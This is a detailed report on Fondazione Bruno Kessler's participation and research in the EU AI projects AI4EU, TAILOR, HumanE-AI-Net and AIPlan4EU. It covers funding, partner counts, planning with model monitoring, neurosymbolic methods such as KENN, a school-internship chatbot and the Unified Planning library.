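# Fondazione Bruno Kessler in the European AI networks TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net and AI4EU

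## What FBK is and what it means to be a partner in an EU consortium

Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK) is a private non-profit research foundation in Trento, in northern Italy. Between 2019 and 2024 it took part in three EU-funded consortia meant to bring Europe's artificial intelligence (AI) researchers closer together. AI4EU, which began in 2019, set out to build a shared online platform for AI tools and data. TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net both began in September 2020 as networks of excellence, meaning the EU funded them to link research centres across Europe as well as to do research. TAILOR worked on the scientific basis of trustworthy AI, while HumanE-AI-Net worked on AI that extends what people can do.

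Bruno Kessler founded the Istituto Trentino di Cultura (ITC) in 1962. FBK, which the Autonomous Province of Trento set up by law, took over the ITC's legacy in 2007. The AI research dates from the 1980s and was based at IRST (Istituto per la Ricerca Scientifica e Tecnologica), an institute of the ITC. In its English company profile, FBK traces this work to collaboration with early figures in the field, among them Luigi Stringa, Tomaso Poggio and John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". FBK therefore had about three decades of experience in AI research when it joined AI4EU.

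The same profile, from 2024, lists more than 620 researchers, developers and support workers, with 150 doctoral students and 12 research centres. FBK's b2match page for a 2025 networking event, *Fondazione Bruno Kessler*, lists over 450 researchers and 140 doctoral students, which is consistent because the 620 includes support staff. An earlier company profile by Fondazione Bruno Kessler (2020) lists only six centres, so growth has been quick, at least on paper. Besides AI, FBK's centres cover religious studies, Italian-German history, theoretical nuclear physics and sustainable energy, and a clean room at FBK makes radiation detectors for physics experiments.

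### From call to deliverable

An EU research project starts with a call, in which the European Commission invites proposals on set topics. Organisations form a group, write a proposal together, and compete with other groups. TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net both came out of the topic ICT-48-2020. According to DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, this topic asked for networks of AI excellence centres. It also led to AI4Media and ELISE, so TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net were each one of several European AI networks. AI4EU answered an earlier topic, ICT-26-2018. TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net and AI4EU all belonged to Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020.

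The winning group signs a grant agreement with the Commission, which fixes the work, the budget and the deadlines. One member, the coordinator, runs the project and answers to the Commission. The others are partners, and each carries out an agreed share of the work for a share of the money. For projects of this type the EU can pay the whole bill: the University of Pisa, a partner in TAILOR, gives the project's cost and its EU funding as the same €12 million. Some organisations take part at one remove, as "linked third parties". Such an organisation has a legal tie to a partner and does work under the grant agreement's conditions, but did not sign the agreement. (This sounds like a lawyer's distinction, but it turns out to explain most of the disagreement over how many partners these projects had.)

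The project's work is divided into work packages, and each work package into tasks, with one organisation leading each task. An ordinary partner can also lead a work package, as DFKI did in TAILOR for collaboration with industry. Tasks produce deliverables for the Commission, each with a number and a due date. TAILOR's *Handbook on Trustworthy AI*, for example, is deliverable D3.3, from the third work package, with a first version due in month 22 of the project and a second in month 46.

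Partners also write reports to the Commission jointly. As AI4EU was ending, its coordination team reminded members that two reports were due by the end of February 2022 and asked every partner to contribute. One was a periodic report with a technical and a financial part, and the other was a final report with a certificate on the accounts. Such reports cover the consortium as a whole, so it can be hard to tell from them what one partner out of eighty did.

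### The three projects in figures

| Project | Coordinator | Dates | Partners, coordinator included | EU money | FBK's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4EU | Thales SIX GTS France | January 2019 to December 2021 | 80 | €20,667,674.28 | €325,556.25 (about 1.6%) |
| TAILOR | Linköping University, Sweden | September 2020 to August 2024 | 54 | €12,000,000 | no figure found |
| HumanE-AI-Net | DFKI, Germany | September 2020 to August 2024 | 53 | €11,996,875 | €210,000 (about 1.75%) |

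FBK's two amounts come from its own project pages, *AI4EU* and *HUMAN-AI-NET*. A search of CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, found no amount for FBK in TAILOR. The average of about €222,000 per TAILOR partner is not a reliable guide to FBK's share, because shares varied. The University of Pisa's was €103,437.50, less than half the average.

The sources disagree on several entries in the table. The easiest conflict to resolve is the length of the two networks. Fondazione Bruno Kessler's project page lists HumanE-AI-Net at 36 months, ending in August 2023, while the University of Bologna's *HumanE-AI-Net* page lists 48 months, ending in August 2024. For TAILOR, the University of Bologna gives 36 months, ending in August 2023, but Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *H2020* entry gives an end date of 31 August 2024. Both networks were almost certainly planned for three years and then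 extended by a fourth. The handbook supports this for TAILOR, because it includes a month 46 (June 2024), which a 36-month project would not have. The EU total for HumanE-AI-Net is identical to the euro in the 36-month and 48-month versions, so the extra year seems to have come without extra money.

Linköping University's *TAILOR* page lists 54 full partners, while CORDIS's *AI systems made safe, transparent and reliable* lists 58 participants. The CORDIS figure includes five linked third parties but excludes the coordinator, Linköping, which is counted separately. Subtracting the five and adding Linköping gives 54. Neither figure includes the roughly 100 other laboratories that joined TAILOR as network members without being partners in the grant.

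For HumanE-AI-Net, the CORDIS entry *Making artificial intelligence human-centric* has 59 participants. Leaving out the six linked third parties and adding the coordinator, as before, gives 54 organisations, one more than the 53 that the coordinator, DFKI, lists on its *HumanE-AI-Net* page. The extra entry is an organisation at a London address. CORDIS also marks one British partner, the Knowledge 4 All Foundation in Redhill, as having left, so the London organisation may be its replacement, or the same body after a move. The table uses DFKI's figure of 53.

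AI4EU has the least consistent partner counts of the three. When the project launched, EUbusiness' *European AI platform launches with EUR 20m EU funding* reported 79 organisations. The project's own description, reproduced on CORDIS, gives 80 partners in 21 countries. The participant list in CORDIS's *Boosting Europe's artificial intelligence capacity* names 90 organisations besides the coordinator. Seven of them are linked third parties, which leaves 84 signatories including the coordinator. The list keeps organisations that dropped out and presumably adds any that joined later, so it is longer than the membership at any one time. Eighty is the best single figure for the consortium as the Commission funded it.

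### What the word "partner" does and does not imply

FBK's status as a partner in these projects implies that it signed a grant agreement, took on a share of the work and received EU money for doing it. This is a greater commitment than joining a network or writing a letter of support. But a partner may have had no say in the project's aims and may not have led any part of it, and a consortium's results can't be credited to FBK just because it was a member. The University of Trento was also a partner in TAILOR in its own right, so "Trento" in a TAILOR document may well not mean FBK.

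Funding gives a rough idea of the scale of FBK's role. In AI4EU its share was €325,556, somewhat more than the average of about €258,000 across 80 partners. In HumanE-AI-Net its share was €210,000, slightly less than the average of about €226,000 across 53 partners. Spread over four years, €210,000 is €52,500 a year, perhaps enough for one early-career researcher. FBK, with more than 600 staff, could take on a commitment of that size without reorganising, and the consortium could have survived FBK's withdrawal.

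A partner with a small budget can still influence the science. One researcher can write a paper that everyone else in the network uses, and a task leader with a modest share of the budget can decide how a dozen others frame a problem. Whether FBK led a work package or task, and whether its people's names are on the deliverables and papers, is therefore better evidence of its influence than its budget. FBK's own pages have a full paragraph on what it undertook to do in AI4EU, but nothing under the heading "FBK role" for HumanE-AI-Net.

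### Did FBK lead AI4EU?

In its 2024 company profile, FBK claims a much larger role than partner, writing that it "leads" several important European platforms and "projects such as AI4EU, AI@EDGE, AgrifoodTEF". The Italian version (Fondazione Bruno Kessler, 2024) uses the verb *guida*, which means the same, so the wording doesn't appear to be a translation error.

In March 2024, FBK wrote that it "leads" AI4EU, but the official CORDIS record lists a coordinator based in Gennevilliers, near Paris, and lists FBK, in Trento, as a participant. *EU Project : AI4EU* (2019), from the European Science-Media Hub, names the coordinator as Thales SIX GTS France, part of the French technology and defence group Thales. The European Commission also names Thales as coordinator in an article on the platform's later history. On its own AI4EU project page, FBK does not claim to have led the project. The present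 tense in FBK's 2024 statement is also wrong, because AI4EU had ended more than two years earlier.

The company profile is wrong to describe Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK) as leading AI4EU. Probably someone compiled a list of well-known projects and described FBK as leading all of them. The claim has some basis for AgrifoodTEF, a European network of sites for testing AI and robotics in farming and food, since FBK coordinates at least the Italian node. In AI4EU, FBK undertook to "steer the process of integrating" other partners' contributions into a common framework for human-centred AI. A reader could call that leading a strand of the research, but not leading the project.

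### Four terms

The names and aims of these projects draw on the terms "trustworthy AI" and "human-centred AI", which sound almost interchangeable. FBK's scientific contribution is based on two more technical ideas, automated planning and neurosymbolic AI.

An expert group's 2019 guidelines for the European Commission define *trustworthy AI* as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. In CORDIS's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*, TAILOR's coordinators ask how a radiologist can trust a system that analyses medical images. Beyond a good average score on old scans, the radiologist would want to know that the system works as well on women as on men and does not fail on images from a new scanner, and would want some account of why it flagged a particular patient. DFKI similarly divides trustworthy AI into explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, reproducibility, privacy and sustainability.

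*Human-centred AI* is AI meant to extend people's abilities and respect their autonomy rather than replace them. One example is a writing aid that marks a clumsy sentence and suggests another, but leaves the choice to the writer. FBK was using this language before HumanE-AI-Net existed. In its January 2020 company profile, it described its vision as AI that collaborates with humans and "does not replace" them.

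Trustworthiness and human-centredness differ in emphasis: the first is mainly about whether people have good grounds to rely on a system, and the second is about how the system affects the people who use it. A system that read scans with no doctor involved might be accurate, fair, secure and legal, and hospitals might have good reason to rely on it, while their radiologists slowly lost the skill of reading scans. Conversely, a writing aid might leave every decision to the writer but give bad advice. In practice the consortia did not keep the terms separate. TAILOR's official objective includes the phrase "human-centered Trustworthy AI", and HumanE-AI-Net's core challenge includes making AI "robust" and "trustworthy".

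*Automated planning* means computing a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, using a model of what each action does. Suppose a household robot has to make tea. For each action, the model lists the conditions that must hold beforehand and the changes that follow. Boiling requires water in the kettle and makes it hot. Pouring requires hot water in the kettle and a cup on the table, and fills the cup. The planner searches for a sequence in which each action's conditions are met and the last action leaves tea in the cup. Nobody has to write out the recipe, and if the kettle is already full, the planner leaves out the step of filling it. The plan depends on the model being accurate. If the model omits that the kettle must be plugged in, the robot can follow a plan that appears correct but fails to heat the water.

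*Neurosymbolic AI* combines neural networks, which learn from data, with explicit logical rules. For example, a phone app that reads a photographed restaurant bill can use a neural network to recognise the printed digits. If one figure is too smudged for the network to distinguish a 1 from a 7, the app can work out which it is from the other digits and the rule that the items must add up to the total.

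TAILOR's case for funding joined these technical ideas to the political one. Its coordinators blamed part of the lack of trust in AI on "black-box" methods, which learn from data alone and whose workings people cannot readily follow. They proposed adding symbolic methods, optimisation, reasoning and planning, and held that trustworthiness "can only be achieved" through such a combination. This was a premise of the consortium's funding application, not a finding, so "only" is a strong word. The premise suited FBK, which had promised AI4EU a framework for integrating logical reasoning with statistical inference more than a year before TAILOR began.

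## Joining reasoning and learning: FBK's research in TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net

TAILOR's premise is that trustworthy AI must combine learning, reasoning and optimisation (searching for the best of many possible choices). Most of FBK's work in TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net amounts to trying out one part of this premise, combining learning and reasoning.

TAILOR argued for combining reasoning and learning in its plans for machines that act on their own. Someone who builds such a machine can write out its behaviour by hand, which is expensive and for some jobs impossible, or train a deep neural network and give up understanding why the machine acts as it does. A planner avoids part of this dilemma because it works from an explicit model of what each action does. An engineer can look up the predicted result of pushing a door, for example, and can check a whole plan against a safety rule before the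 robot moves. The same model can also be used for new goals. But people mostly write these models by hand, so TAILOR's partners wanted to use learning to produce readable models from raw data such as camera images.

That argument predates ChatGPT, and parts of it have held up poorly. TAILOR's partners had pointed to deep learning's difficulty in transferring knowledge between related tasks, and they planned to impose symbolic structure rather than expect it to emerge from training. Large models with no built-in planner or rule base now write working software, solve hard mathematical problems and carry out long tasks step by step, so those who doubted TAILOR's premise have been largely right about what AI can do without built-in reasoning.

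The premise was about trust, though, and a model can be very capable without anyone being able to follow how it works. The leading systems are also arguably less purely neural than they look. Van Krieken (2024), in *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems*, calls ChatGPT with plugins "a clear example of a neurosymbolic reasoning system", because it passes some of its work to calculators, databases and other programs. This is fair for the arithmetic, since anyone can check a calculator. But the language model still determines when to call the calculator and what to enter, and no engineer can look that up in a list of rules. The premise seems to hold only in the weaker form that an explicit model makes a system easier to check.

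### Task 5.4: noticing when the model is wrong

A plan depends on the accuracy of the model behind it, and FBK's part in TAILOR started from that weakness. FBK's Paolo Traverso led Task 5.4, on monitoring and controlling an AI system's actions in the real world. The task belonged to the work package on acting, in which six organisations led one task each, according to Giuseppe De Giacomo's slides *WP5*.

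In the project's first 36 months, FBK was to study how a system can detect and correct problems in its model, learn from its failures, and combine human knowledge with what it finds in data. It was also to study models that mix readable facts, such as "the door is open", with learned features that people can't interpret. The ultimate aim was to keep the system's decisions open to human control and oversight.

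Suppose a delivery robot's model has an entry for pushing a door. The robot must be at the door and the door must be shut before the push, which leaves the door open. The robot plans to push the door and roll through.

The robot pushes the door, then compares the model's prediction (door open) with the camera image (door shut). Because it monitors its actions, it stops and looks for a reason instead of driving into the door. It takes another picture in case the camera was wrong, then pushes harder in case the first push was too weak. When the door still doesn't move, the most likely remaining explanation is that the model lacks a condition. The robot checks its records of earlier pushes and finds that every door that opened was unlocked, while this one is locked. It adds "the door must be unlocked" to the conditions for pushing. From then on, the planner puts unlocking before pushing, or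 picks another route if the robot has no key.

However, many explanations can fit a single failure. If all the doors that opened happened to be white and this one is brown, "the door must be white" fits the records just as well. A readable model helps here because a caretaker can see the new condition, recognise it as silly and delete it. The caretaker couldn't read the change if a neural network had made it by adjusting a few million weights.

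### A robot that teaches itself what "open" looks like

All of this assumes that the robot can tell an open door from a shut one. In *Planning for Learning Object Properties*, Lamanna, Serafini and colleagues (2023) had robots teach themselves such distinctions. Each robot started with a planning model, a ready-made network that found and named objects, and untrained networks for properties such as *open* or *dirty*. The researchers gave the planner extra actions for observing an object, exploring for more objects and training a network, so that the robot could plan how to learn to recognise a switched-on television just as it would plan for any other goal.

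For that goal the planner produces a plan in six steps: go to the television, turn it on, photograph it from several angles, turn it off, photograph it again, and train the network. The robot labels the photographs itself. It labels the first batch "on" because, according to its planning model, a television is on after the robot has turned it on. If it has too few pictures, it makes a new plan and looks for another television.

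Lamanna and colleagues tested this in iTHOR, a photorealistic simulator of kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. They used four properties and 32 types of object, which gave 38 combinations because not every property applies to every type (a laptop can be open but not full). The robot could make 2,000 small moves, such as rolling forward 30 centimetres, in each of 20 test environments. They ran the experiment once with an object detector that made mistakes and once with a perfect one. For a property such as "dirty", precision in the table is the share of objects the network labels dirty that are dirty, and recall is the share of dirty objects that it finds.

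| Property | Precision, imperfect detector | Recall, imperfect detector | Precision, perfect detector | Recall, perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Filled | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Open | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Switched on | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Networks that learned from pictures the researchers had collected themselves reached a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.84. With the imperfect detector, networks that learned from the robot's own pictures had the same precision but a recall of 0.71, meaning they missed more cases.

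The kettle network scored only 0.25 and 0.40 even with perfect detection, which makes sense because nobody can see from outside whether a kettle is full. For beds, perfect detection lowered precision from 0.95 to 0.57. The detector could recognise a bed from one corner, so the robot collected photographs of bed corners, which show little about whether the bed is dirty. Each network was also trained and tested in the same environment, so the scores don't show how a robot that had learned "dirty" in one kitchen would do in another.

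The researchers also tried the method on Pepper, a humanoid robot, with four combinations of object and state, such as open books and filled cups. For each combination, Pepper photographed seven objects 100 times each, and the researchers used four objects for training and three for testing. Average precision was 0.88 and recall 0.95. But Pepper handles objects poorly, so it asked a person what state the object was in and then asked the person to change it. In effect, the person supplied the labels, although the method is meant to remove the need for manual labelling.

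This method provides about half of what a robot needs for the problem in Task 5.4. The robot learns to notice when an action has failed, but it learns this by trusting its model of what actions do. If it tries to turn on an unplugged television, it labels the dark screen "on". The robot needs good perception to correct its model, but training that perception requires a good model. Lamanna and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, and suggest that real robots use the method to improve perception they already have. In a follow-up, *Learning to Act for Perceiving in Partially Unknown Environments* (2023), Lamanna and co-authors had an agent use its network's confidence to learn in which situations it can perceive a property.

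TAILOR partly supported the object-properties paper, according to its acknowledgements, as did an Italian programme, a Swedish programme and AIPlan4EU, a separate EU project on planning tools. CORDIS's *Bringing AI Planning to the European AI On-Demand Platform* lists the paper as an AIPlan4EU publication. Three of the seven authors have FBK addresses, and the others are from Brescia and Örebro. One of the three is Traverso, so the paper is probably linked to Task 5.4.

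### From Humane AI to the micro-projects

FBK was already part of HumanE-AI-Net's forerunner, Humane AI, which began in March 2019. According to *Human-centered artificial intelligence* (Romano, 2019), FBK was one of 35 partners in the project, which aimed to develop a European research agenda for AI that extends human intelligence. In June 2019 the partners met at the Sorbonne in Paris for workshops on meaning and understanding, interaction with people, fairness and transparency, and education. Marco Pistore and Bernardo Magnini took part for FBK. The research itself came later, with the larger HumanE-AI-Net.

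Much of the research in HumanE-AI-Net was done in micro-projects, short joint studies by a few partners. Fondazione Bruno Kessler credits its Data and Knowledge Management unit with two, one on integrating reasoning and learning and one on contextual default reasoning. The number appears to be three, since Bozzato (2023), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists two on contextual reasoning alone. The first ran from January to May 2021 with TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna. The second ran from September 2022 to March 2023 with TU Wien and the German company Bosch, and was about generating complex traffic scenes as data for autonomous vehicles.

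FBK has long worked on contextual reasoning. FBK Magazine's *Luciano Serafini* describes Serafini, the head of the unit, as the main contributor, with Fausto Giunchiglia, to multi-context systems, an approach that goes back about 30 years. In this approach, a statement may be true in one setting and false in another, so a computer should keep track of which setting it is reasoning about. A default is a rule that holds unless something overrides it.

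*Reasoning on Multi-Relational Contextual Hierarchies via Answer Set Programming with Algebraic Measures* (Bozzato, Eiter and Kiesel, 2021) illustrates this with a company. In 2019 its worldwide policy assigns supervisors to electronics by default, and one branch has them work on site by default. In 2020 the branch moves its supervisors to robotics and to remote work. Nobody can be in both electronics and robotics, or both on site and remote, so the rules now conflict. The right conclusions are that a supervisor at that branch works on site in electronics in 2019 and remotely in robotics in 2020. The company issues no new rules in 2021, so the 2020 conclusions should carry over.

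People do this without thinking, but it is difficult for a computer because the example involves two kinds of override. A local rule beats a worldwide one, and a newer rule beats an older one. FBK's earlier framework could handle only the first kind. Bozzato and colleagues tag each default with the kind of override it permits. The system may set a default aside only where the facts contradict it. If several exceptions would resolve a conflict, it chooses the ones that keep the more specific or more recent rule. If those two criteria favour different rules, a fixed ranking decides between them (in the example, time comes first).

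The paper from the 2021 micro-project was published in the journal *Theory and Practice of Logic Programming*. The project's poster, *Reasoning on Contextual Hierarchies via ASP with Algebraic Measures* (2021), also points to a prototype called CKRew in the catalogue of the AI-on-Demand platform. CKRew translates the company's rules into answer set programming, in which the user states conditions and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that meet them. It covers only cases where the contexts refer to each other in a restricted way, so that one default's status never depends on that of a default in another context. The project with Bosch probably produced a 2023 workshop paper on scene generation, which Bozzato lists with several co-authors, including two from TU Wien.

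### KENN: adding a rule to a neural network

The micro-project on integrating reasoning and learning brought together FBK and Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. AI4Europe, the website of the AI-on-Demand platform, lists Serafini and Amsterdam's Frank van Harmelen as the project's leads. The project built on KENN (Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks), which Alessandro Daniele and Serafini had developed at FBK by 2019. FBK therefore brought KENN to HumanE-AI-Net rather than developing it within the network.

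A neural network that labels photographs may be fairly sure that a picture shows a dog and yet doubt that it shows an animal. KENN adds a final layer that shifts the network's scores towards agreement with a rule, here "every dog is an animal". Logicians write this as "not dog, or animal", which is true as soon as either half is true. In Daniele and Serafini (2020), *Neural Networks Enhancement with Logical Knowledge*, each half receives a share of the rule's weight *w*:

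$$\delta_i = w \cdot \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

Here *v* is the raw score of each half, before the network converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The half that is already closer to being true gets the larger increase, which keeps the change to the network's original prediction small.

With a weight of 2, suppose the raw scores are 2 for "dog" and −1 for "animal", which correspond to confidences of about 0.88 and 0.27. The raw score of "not dog" is the score of "dog" with its sign reversed, or −2. Based on the scores −2 and −1, the formula gives about 0.54 of the weight to "not dog" and 1.46 to "animal". The score of "animal" rises from −1 to 0.46, and its confidence from 0.27 to 0.61. Raising "not dog" lowers the score of "dog" from 2 to 1.46, and its confidence from 0.88 to 0.81. The network still assigns "dog" a high confidence, and now also rates "animal" as more likely than not.

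The result is still not fully consistent, since "dog" remains more certain than "animal". Because a rule may be wrong, KENN learns its weight from the training data. If the examples keep contradicting a rule, its weight can fall to zero, which leaves the rule with no effect. This is sensible for rules of thumb such as "friends of smokers smoke", but it would be less reassuring for a safety rule that the system must never break.

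Daniele and Serafini tested KENN on Citeseer, a standard collection of scientific papers linked by citations, where the task is to identify each paper's topic. KENN improved on the plain network and beat two other methods that combine learning with logic. An earlier version also did well at recognising relations between objects in pictures, especially relations missing from the training examples.

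### Iterative Local Refinement

KENN works with simple "this or that" rules and makes only small adjustments to the scores. *Refining neural network predictions using background knowledge* (Daniele, van Krieken and colleagues, 2022) introduces Iterative Local Refinement, a method designed to find the smallest change to a network's predictions that would make a rule true, however complex the rule.

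Suppose the rule for a holiday photo is "no snow, and a beach or a lake", and the network gives snow 0.4, beach 0.3 and lake 0.6. In the simplest of the logics they used, "and" takes the lower of two values and "or" takes the higher. Working up from the parts, "no snow" and "beach or lake" both come to 0.6, so the whole rule is true to degree 0.6. To raise it to 1, the method works back down. Both halves must reach 1, so snow drops to 0 and lake, which was closer to 1 than beach, rises to 1. Beach stays at 0.3 because only one of the two has to reach 1. When a longer rule mentions the same thing twice, the two mentions can require different values. The method then repeats the passes up and down, but it isn't guaranteed to succeed.

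Daniele and colleagues first tested Iterative Local Refinement on random logic puzzles with 20 yes-or-no unknowns and 91 conditions, comparing it with Adam, a standard method of gradual numerical improvement. Iterative Local Refinement was much faster and, at its faster setting, settled within two to five steps. Whether it settled on a solution depended on the version of logic. In one version, both methods succeeded, and Iterative Local Refinement made smaller changes. In another, both failed. In the third, Adam got about halfway to a solution, while Iterative Local Refinement made no progress. With only 20 of the 91 conditions, Iterative Local Refinement found solutions in all three versions. The researchers argue that real background knowledge resembles these easier puzzles. This is plausible for facts about dogs and animals, but less obviously so for something like traffic law.

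They then tested it with learning. They trained a network on pairs of handwritten digits, giving it only the sum of each pair and the rules of addition, so it had to learn to recognise the individual digits without labels. With 30,000 examples, Iterative Local Refinement got 96.7% of sums right, against 97.2% for DeepProbLog and 96.8% for Logic Tensor Networks, two established methods (Serafini co-invented the second). With 3,000 examples it had the highest score, 93.4% against about 92.2% for each of the others, but results varied enough between runs that the difference could be due to chance. All the training ran on a 2016 laptop. The experiments were far smaller in scale than today's leading models, and they can't settle whether explicit rules would still help at that size.

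Of FBK's papers from the two networks, this one has perhaps the clearest link to the network it credits. According to the acknowledgements, Daniele and van Krieken "are involved in a HumaneAI Microproject". Van Krieken visited Trento to work with Daniele. As van Krieken recalls, the idea came from van Harmelen and Serafini, who wanted to combine the two younger researchers' backgrounds, and Daniele and van Krieken then shared the work equally. Daniele and colleagues published the final version in the journal *Machine Learning* in March 2023.

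The accuracy figures leave out runs that got stuck, which happened about once in 30 attempts (for Logic Tensor Networks, about once in five). In those runs the network misread every digit by one, up or down. It might read a 3 and a 5 as a 2 and a 6, or as two 4s, and still correctly answer 8. It followed the rules of addition perfectly, but because it misread the digits, it got about half the sums right.

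## A shared platform for AI tools: AI4EU and the projects that continued it

TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net mostly produced research, while AI4EU's main product was a website. The consortium wanted its "AI-on-demand platform" to be a place where a small company could find a ready-made AI component, a dataset or an expert, try the component online, and find training, computing power and funding.

The consortium was trying to solve two problems, the fragmentation of European AI and its dependence on foreign suppliers. A factory might never hear of a program that a university two countries away had already written. In its official report on CORDIS, the consortium called this fragmentation Europe's main weakness, along with a lack of European tools. According to AI4EU's project description, giant companies in North America and China dominated the resources for innovation, and Europe had to respond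 by "bundling, connecting and opening" its own. A good catalogue can do a lot to connect scattered tools but much less to reduce dependence, because listing tools doesn't create new ones.

AI4EU also funded research in five areas listed on FBK's project page: explainable AI (people can follow how a system reached its result), physical AI (it senses and acts in the real world), verifiable AI (engineers can check its behaviour against requirements), collaborative AI (it works with people or other systems) and integrative AI (it combines several methods). Eight industry-led pilot projects tested the platform on practical problems.

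### From a citizens' assistant to a tool for school internships

In AI4EU, FBK undertook work on two frameworks, one for human-centred AI and one for combining logic with statistics. By its own account, its third task was to help develop an AI assistant for citizens dealing with public offices and to test it with public administrations around Trento.

The frameworks are hard to trace. FBK's research page on AI4EU describes only one FBK activity, a tool that matches job descriptions and skills to ESCO, the EU's classification of skills and occupations. KENN, the method for adding rules to neural networks, would fit the promise about logic and statistics, but FBK's pages on AI4EU don't mention it.

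The assistant exists, but in a narrower form than promised. *The AI4Citizen pilot* (Georgara, Kazhamiakin and colleagues, 2023) describes software for Italy's school-work alternation scheme, which requires about 1.5 million pupils aged 15 to 19 to spend time in workplaces. FBK helps to organise the scheme in Trentino. Three of the paper's seven authors are from FBK, and the others are from the German software company SAP and a Spanish AI institute.

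The pilot has three parts: the ESCO matching tool, a chatbot that helps students choose internships, and a program that puts students into teams. The chatbot runs on an SAP product that doesn't learn from its conversations. The developers chose it because they remembered Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users had manipulated. They also kept the students' records inside FBK's system, and the chatbot fetches only what it needs.

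Fifty-five students from three classes tried using the chatbot to pick three internships each. In the first class, a fault stopped 10% of the students from finishing. The rest took less than half an hour and were reasonably satisfied, but they complained that the chatbot led them too firmly and wanted to talk to it more freely. Education experts also compared the program's teams with teams that experienced teachers had formed by hand, and the results favoured the program. Georgara and colleagues conclude that the pilot is ready for real-world deployment. That seems too strong a conclusion for the chatbot, because no school had yet relied on it for a full round of placements.

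### How the matching tool works

A student's CV and a company's offer often describe the same skill in different words. For example, if the student writes "looked after toddlers" and the company asks for "childcare", a search for shared words finds nothing. ESCO provides a common vocabulary of 13,485 skills, and the tool finds the ESCO skills closest in meaning to free text.

It does this with fastText, an open-source program from Facebook that turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding or vector. During training, fastText adjusts the numbers until they help to predict the words that appear nearby. "Nurse" and "doctor" tend to appear in similar company, so they end up with similar numbers. fastText also uses fragments of words:

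$$v_w = u_w + \sum_{s \in S} u_s$$

Here *v* is the final vector for the word *w*, *u* with the subscript *w* is the vector for the whole word, and the sum adds the vectors for the fragments inside it. Using fragments helps in Italian, where related words such as *programmare* (to program) and *programmatore* (programmer) share most of their letters. It also lets fastText build a vector for an unfamiliar word from its fragments.

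A simple way to get a vector for a phrase is to average the vectors of its words. A common measure of how close two phrases are is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Real vectors usually have hundreds of numbers, but the example below uses two invented numbers per phrase. The first roughly represents how much the phrase has to do with reasoning, and the second how much it has to do with animals.

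| Phrase | Invented vector | Similarity to the student's phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Student: "applying scientific methods" | (3, 1) | 1.00 |
| Skill: "problem solving" | (2, 1) | 0.99 |
| Skill: "looking after animals" | (0, 2) | 0.32 |

For "problem solving", the top of the fraction is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 and the bottom is √10 × √5, or about 7.07, which gives a similarity of 0.99. The tool ranks the skills by similarity and suggests the highest-ranked ones. In a real case, Georgara and colleagues entered "application of rules and scientific methods to solve problems", and the tool linked it to "problem solving", "develop strategy to solve problems" and a skill about planning activities.

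The same phrase in Italian gave a similar result. The simplest way to handle Italian text is to compare it with ESCO's Italian names, since ESCO lists the same skills in every language it covers. Vectors can also match text across languages without separate translation. The ESCO website describes a newer model that gives similar vectors to related job titles in different languages.

The tool is useful but modest, since it combines two existing resources. Its vectors carry little information about word order, so the vector for "no experience of programming" may be close to the one for "programming". The tool's code is public, and the pilot's partners published all three parts on the AI4EU platform, where anyone with a similar matching problem could use them.

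### AIPlan4EU

FBK made its largest documented contribution to the platform through a separate project, AIPlan4EU, which ran from January 2021 to December 2023. FBK coordinated the project, and Paolo Traverso headed it. The EU had funded a group of projects to add services to the platform, which lacked automated planning.

Planning software had existed for decades, but few companies outside a small group used it. FBK's *AIPlan4EU* page attributes this to three obstacles: it was hard to find the right technique for a problem, there was no shared standard for using the programs, and few people knew how to describe a real workplace in a form the software could use. FBK (2020) gave the example of a factory shift foreman who can't keep track of everything that affects production. Planning software could suggest what to make next, with the aim of cutting costs or saving energy, and the foreman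 would still decide.

The project had a budget of €5 million and 16 partners at the start. Seven were research organisations: FBK, Germany's DFKI, France's CNRS, and the universities of Örebro, Basel, Brescia and Rome (La Sapienza). The companies included Airbus, Procter & Gamble and the Italian offshore engineering firm Saipem. The French company EasyMile was also an original partner, but it is missing from the later partner list in Micheli's *AIPlan4EU Project description and results*, so it probably left. FBK took on designing and developing the project's central software, which became the Unified Planning library.

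### One interface to many planners

There are many planning programs because planning problems differ in difficulty. If all facts are either true or false, a program can in principle always work out whether a plan exists, although it may take impractically long. If the problem also involves unbounded numbers, no program can do this in every case. Developers therefore write planners for particular kinds of problem. These planners are faster, but users must work out which one fits their problem.

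*Unified Planning* (Micheli, Bit-Monnot and colleagues, *SoftwareX*, 2025) illustrates the library with a battery-powered robot that moves between two locations. The table gives an example of such a problem, with invented battery figures.

| Term | In the robot problem |
|---|---|
| State | The robot is at A and its battery is at 100% |
| Action | Move from one location to the other |
| Precondition | The robot is at the starting point and has at least 10% charge |
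| Effect | The robot is at the other location, with 10 percentage points less charge |
| Goal | The robot is at B |
| Plan | Move from A to B |

The plan leaves the robot at B with 90% charge. If the robot starts with 5%, the precondition fails and no plan exists. The user can add a second action, "charge", which requires the robot to be at A and fills the battery. The planner then finds a two-step plan, charge and then move.

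The user describes all this in the widely used programming language Python instead of one of the specialist languages that planners normally require. The library then checks which features the description contains. The battery level is a number, so the library rules out planners that handle only true-or-false facts. If the user deletes the battery, those planners become available again. If the user adds a second robot and gives each move a duration, the library looks for planners that can schedule overlapping actions. The library can also rewrite some problems into a simpler form that more planners accept.

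*Unified Planning* (Micheli, Arnold and colleagues, 2022) listed three ways of using a planner through an early version of the library. By 2025 there were eight, including checking whether a plan works, repairing a broken plan and improving a plan step by step. A programmer can use one planner to simplify a problem, another to solve it and a third to repair the plan when something goes wrong.

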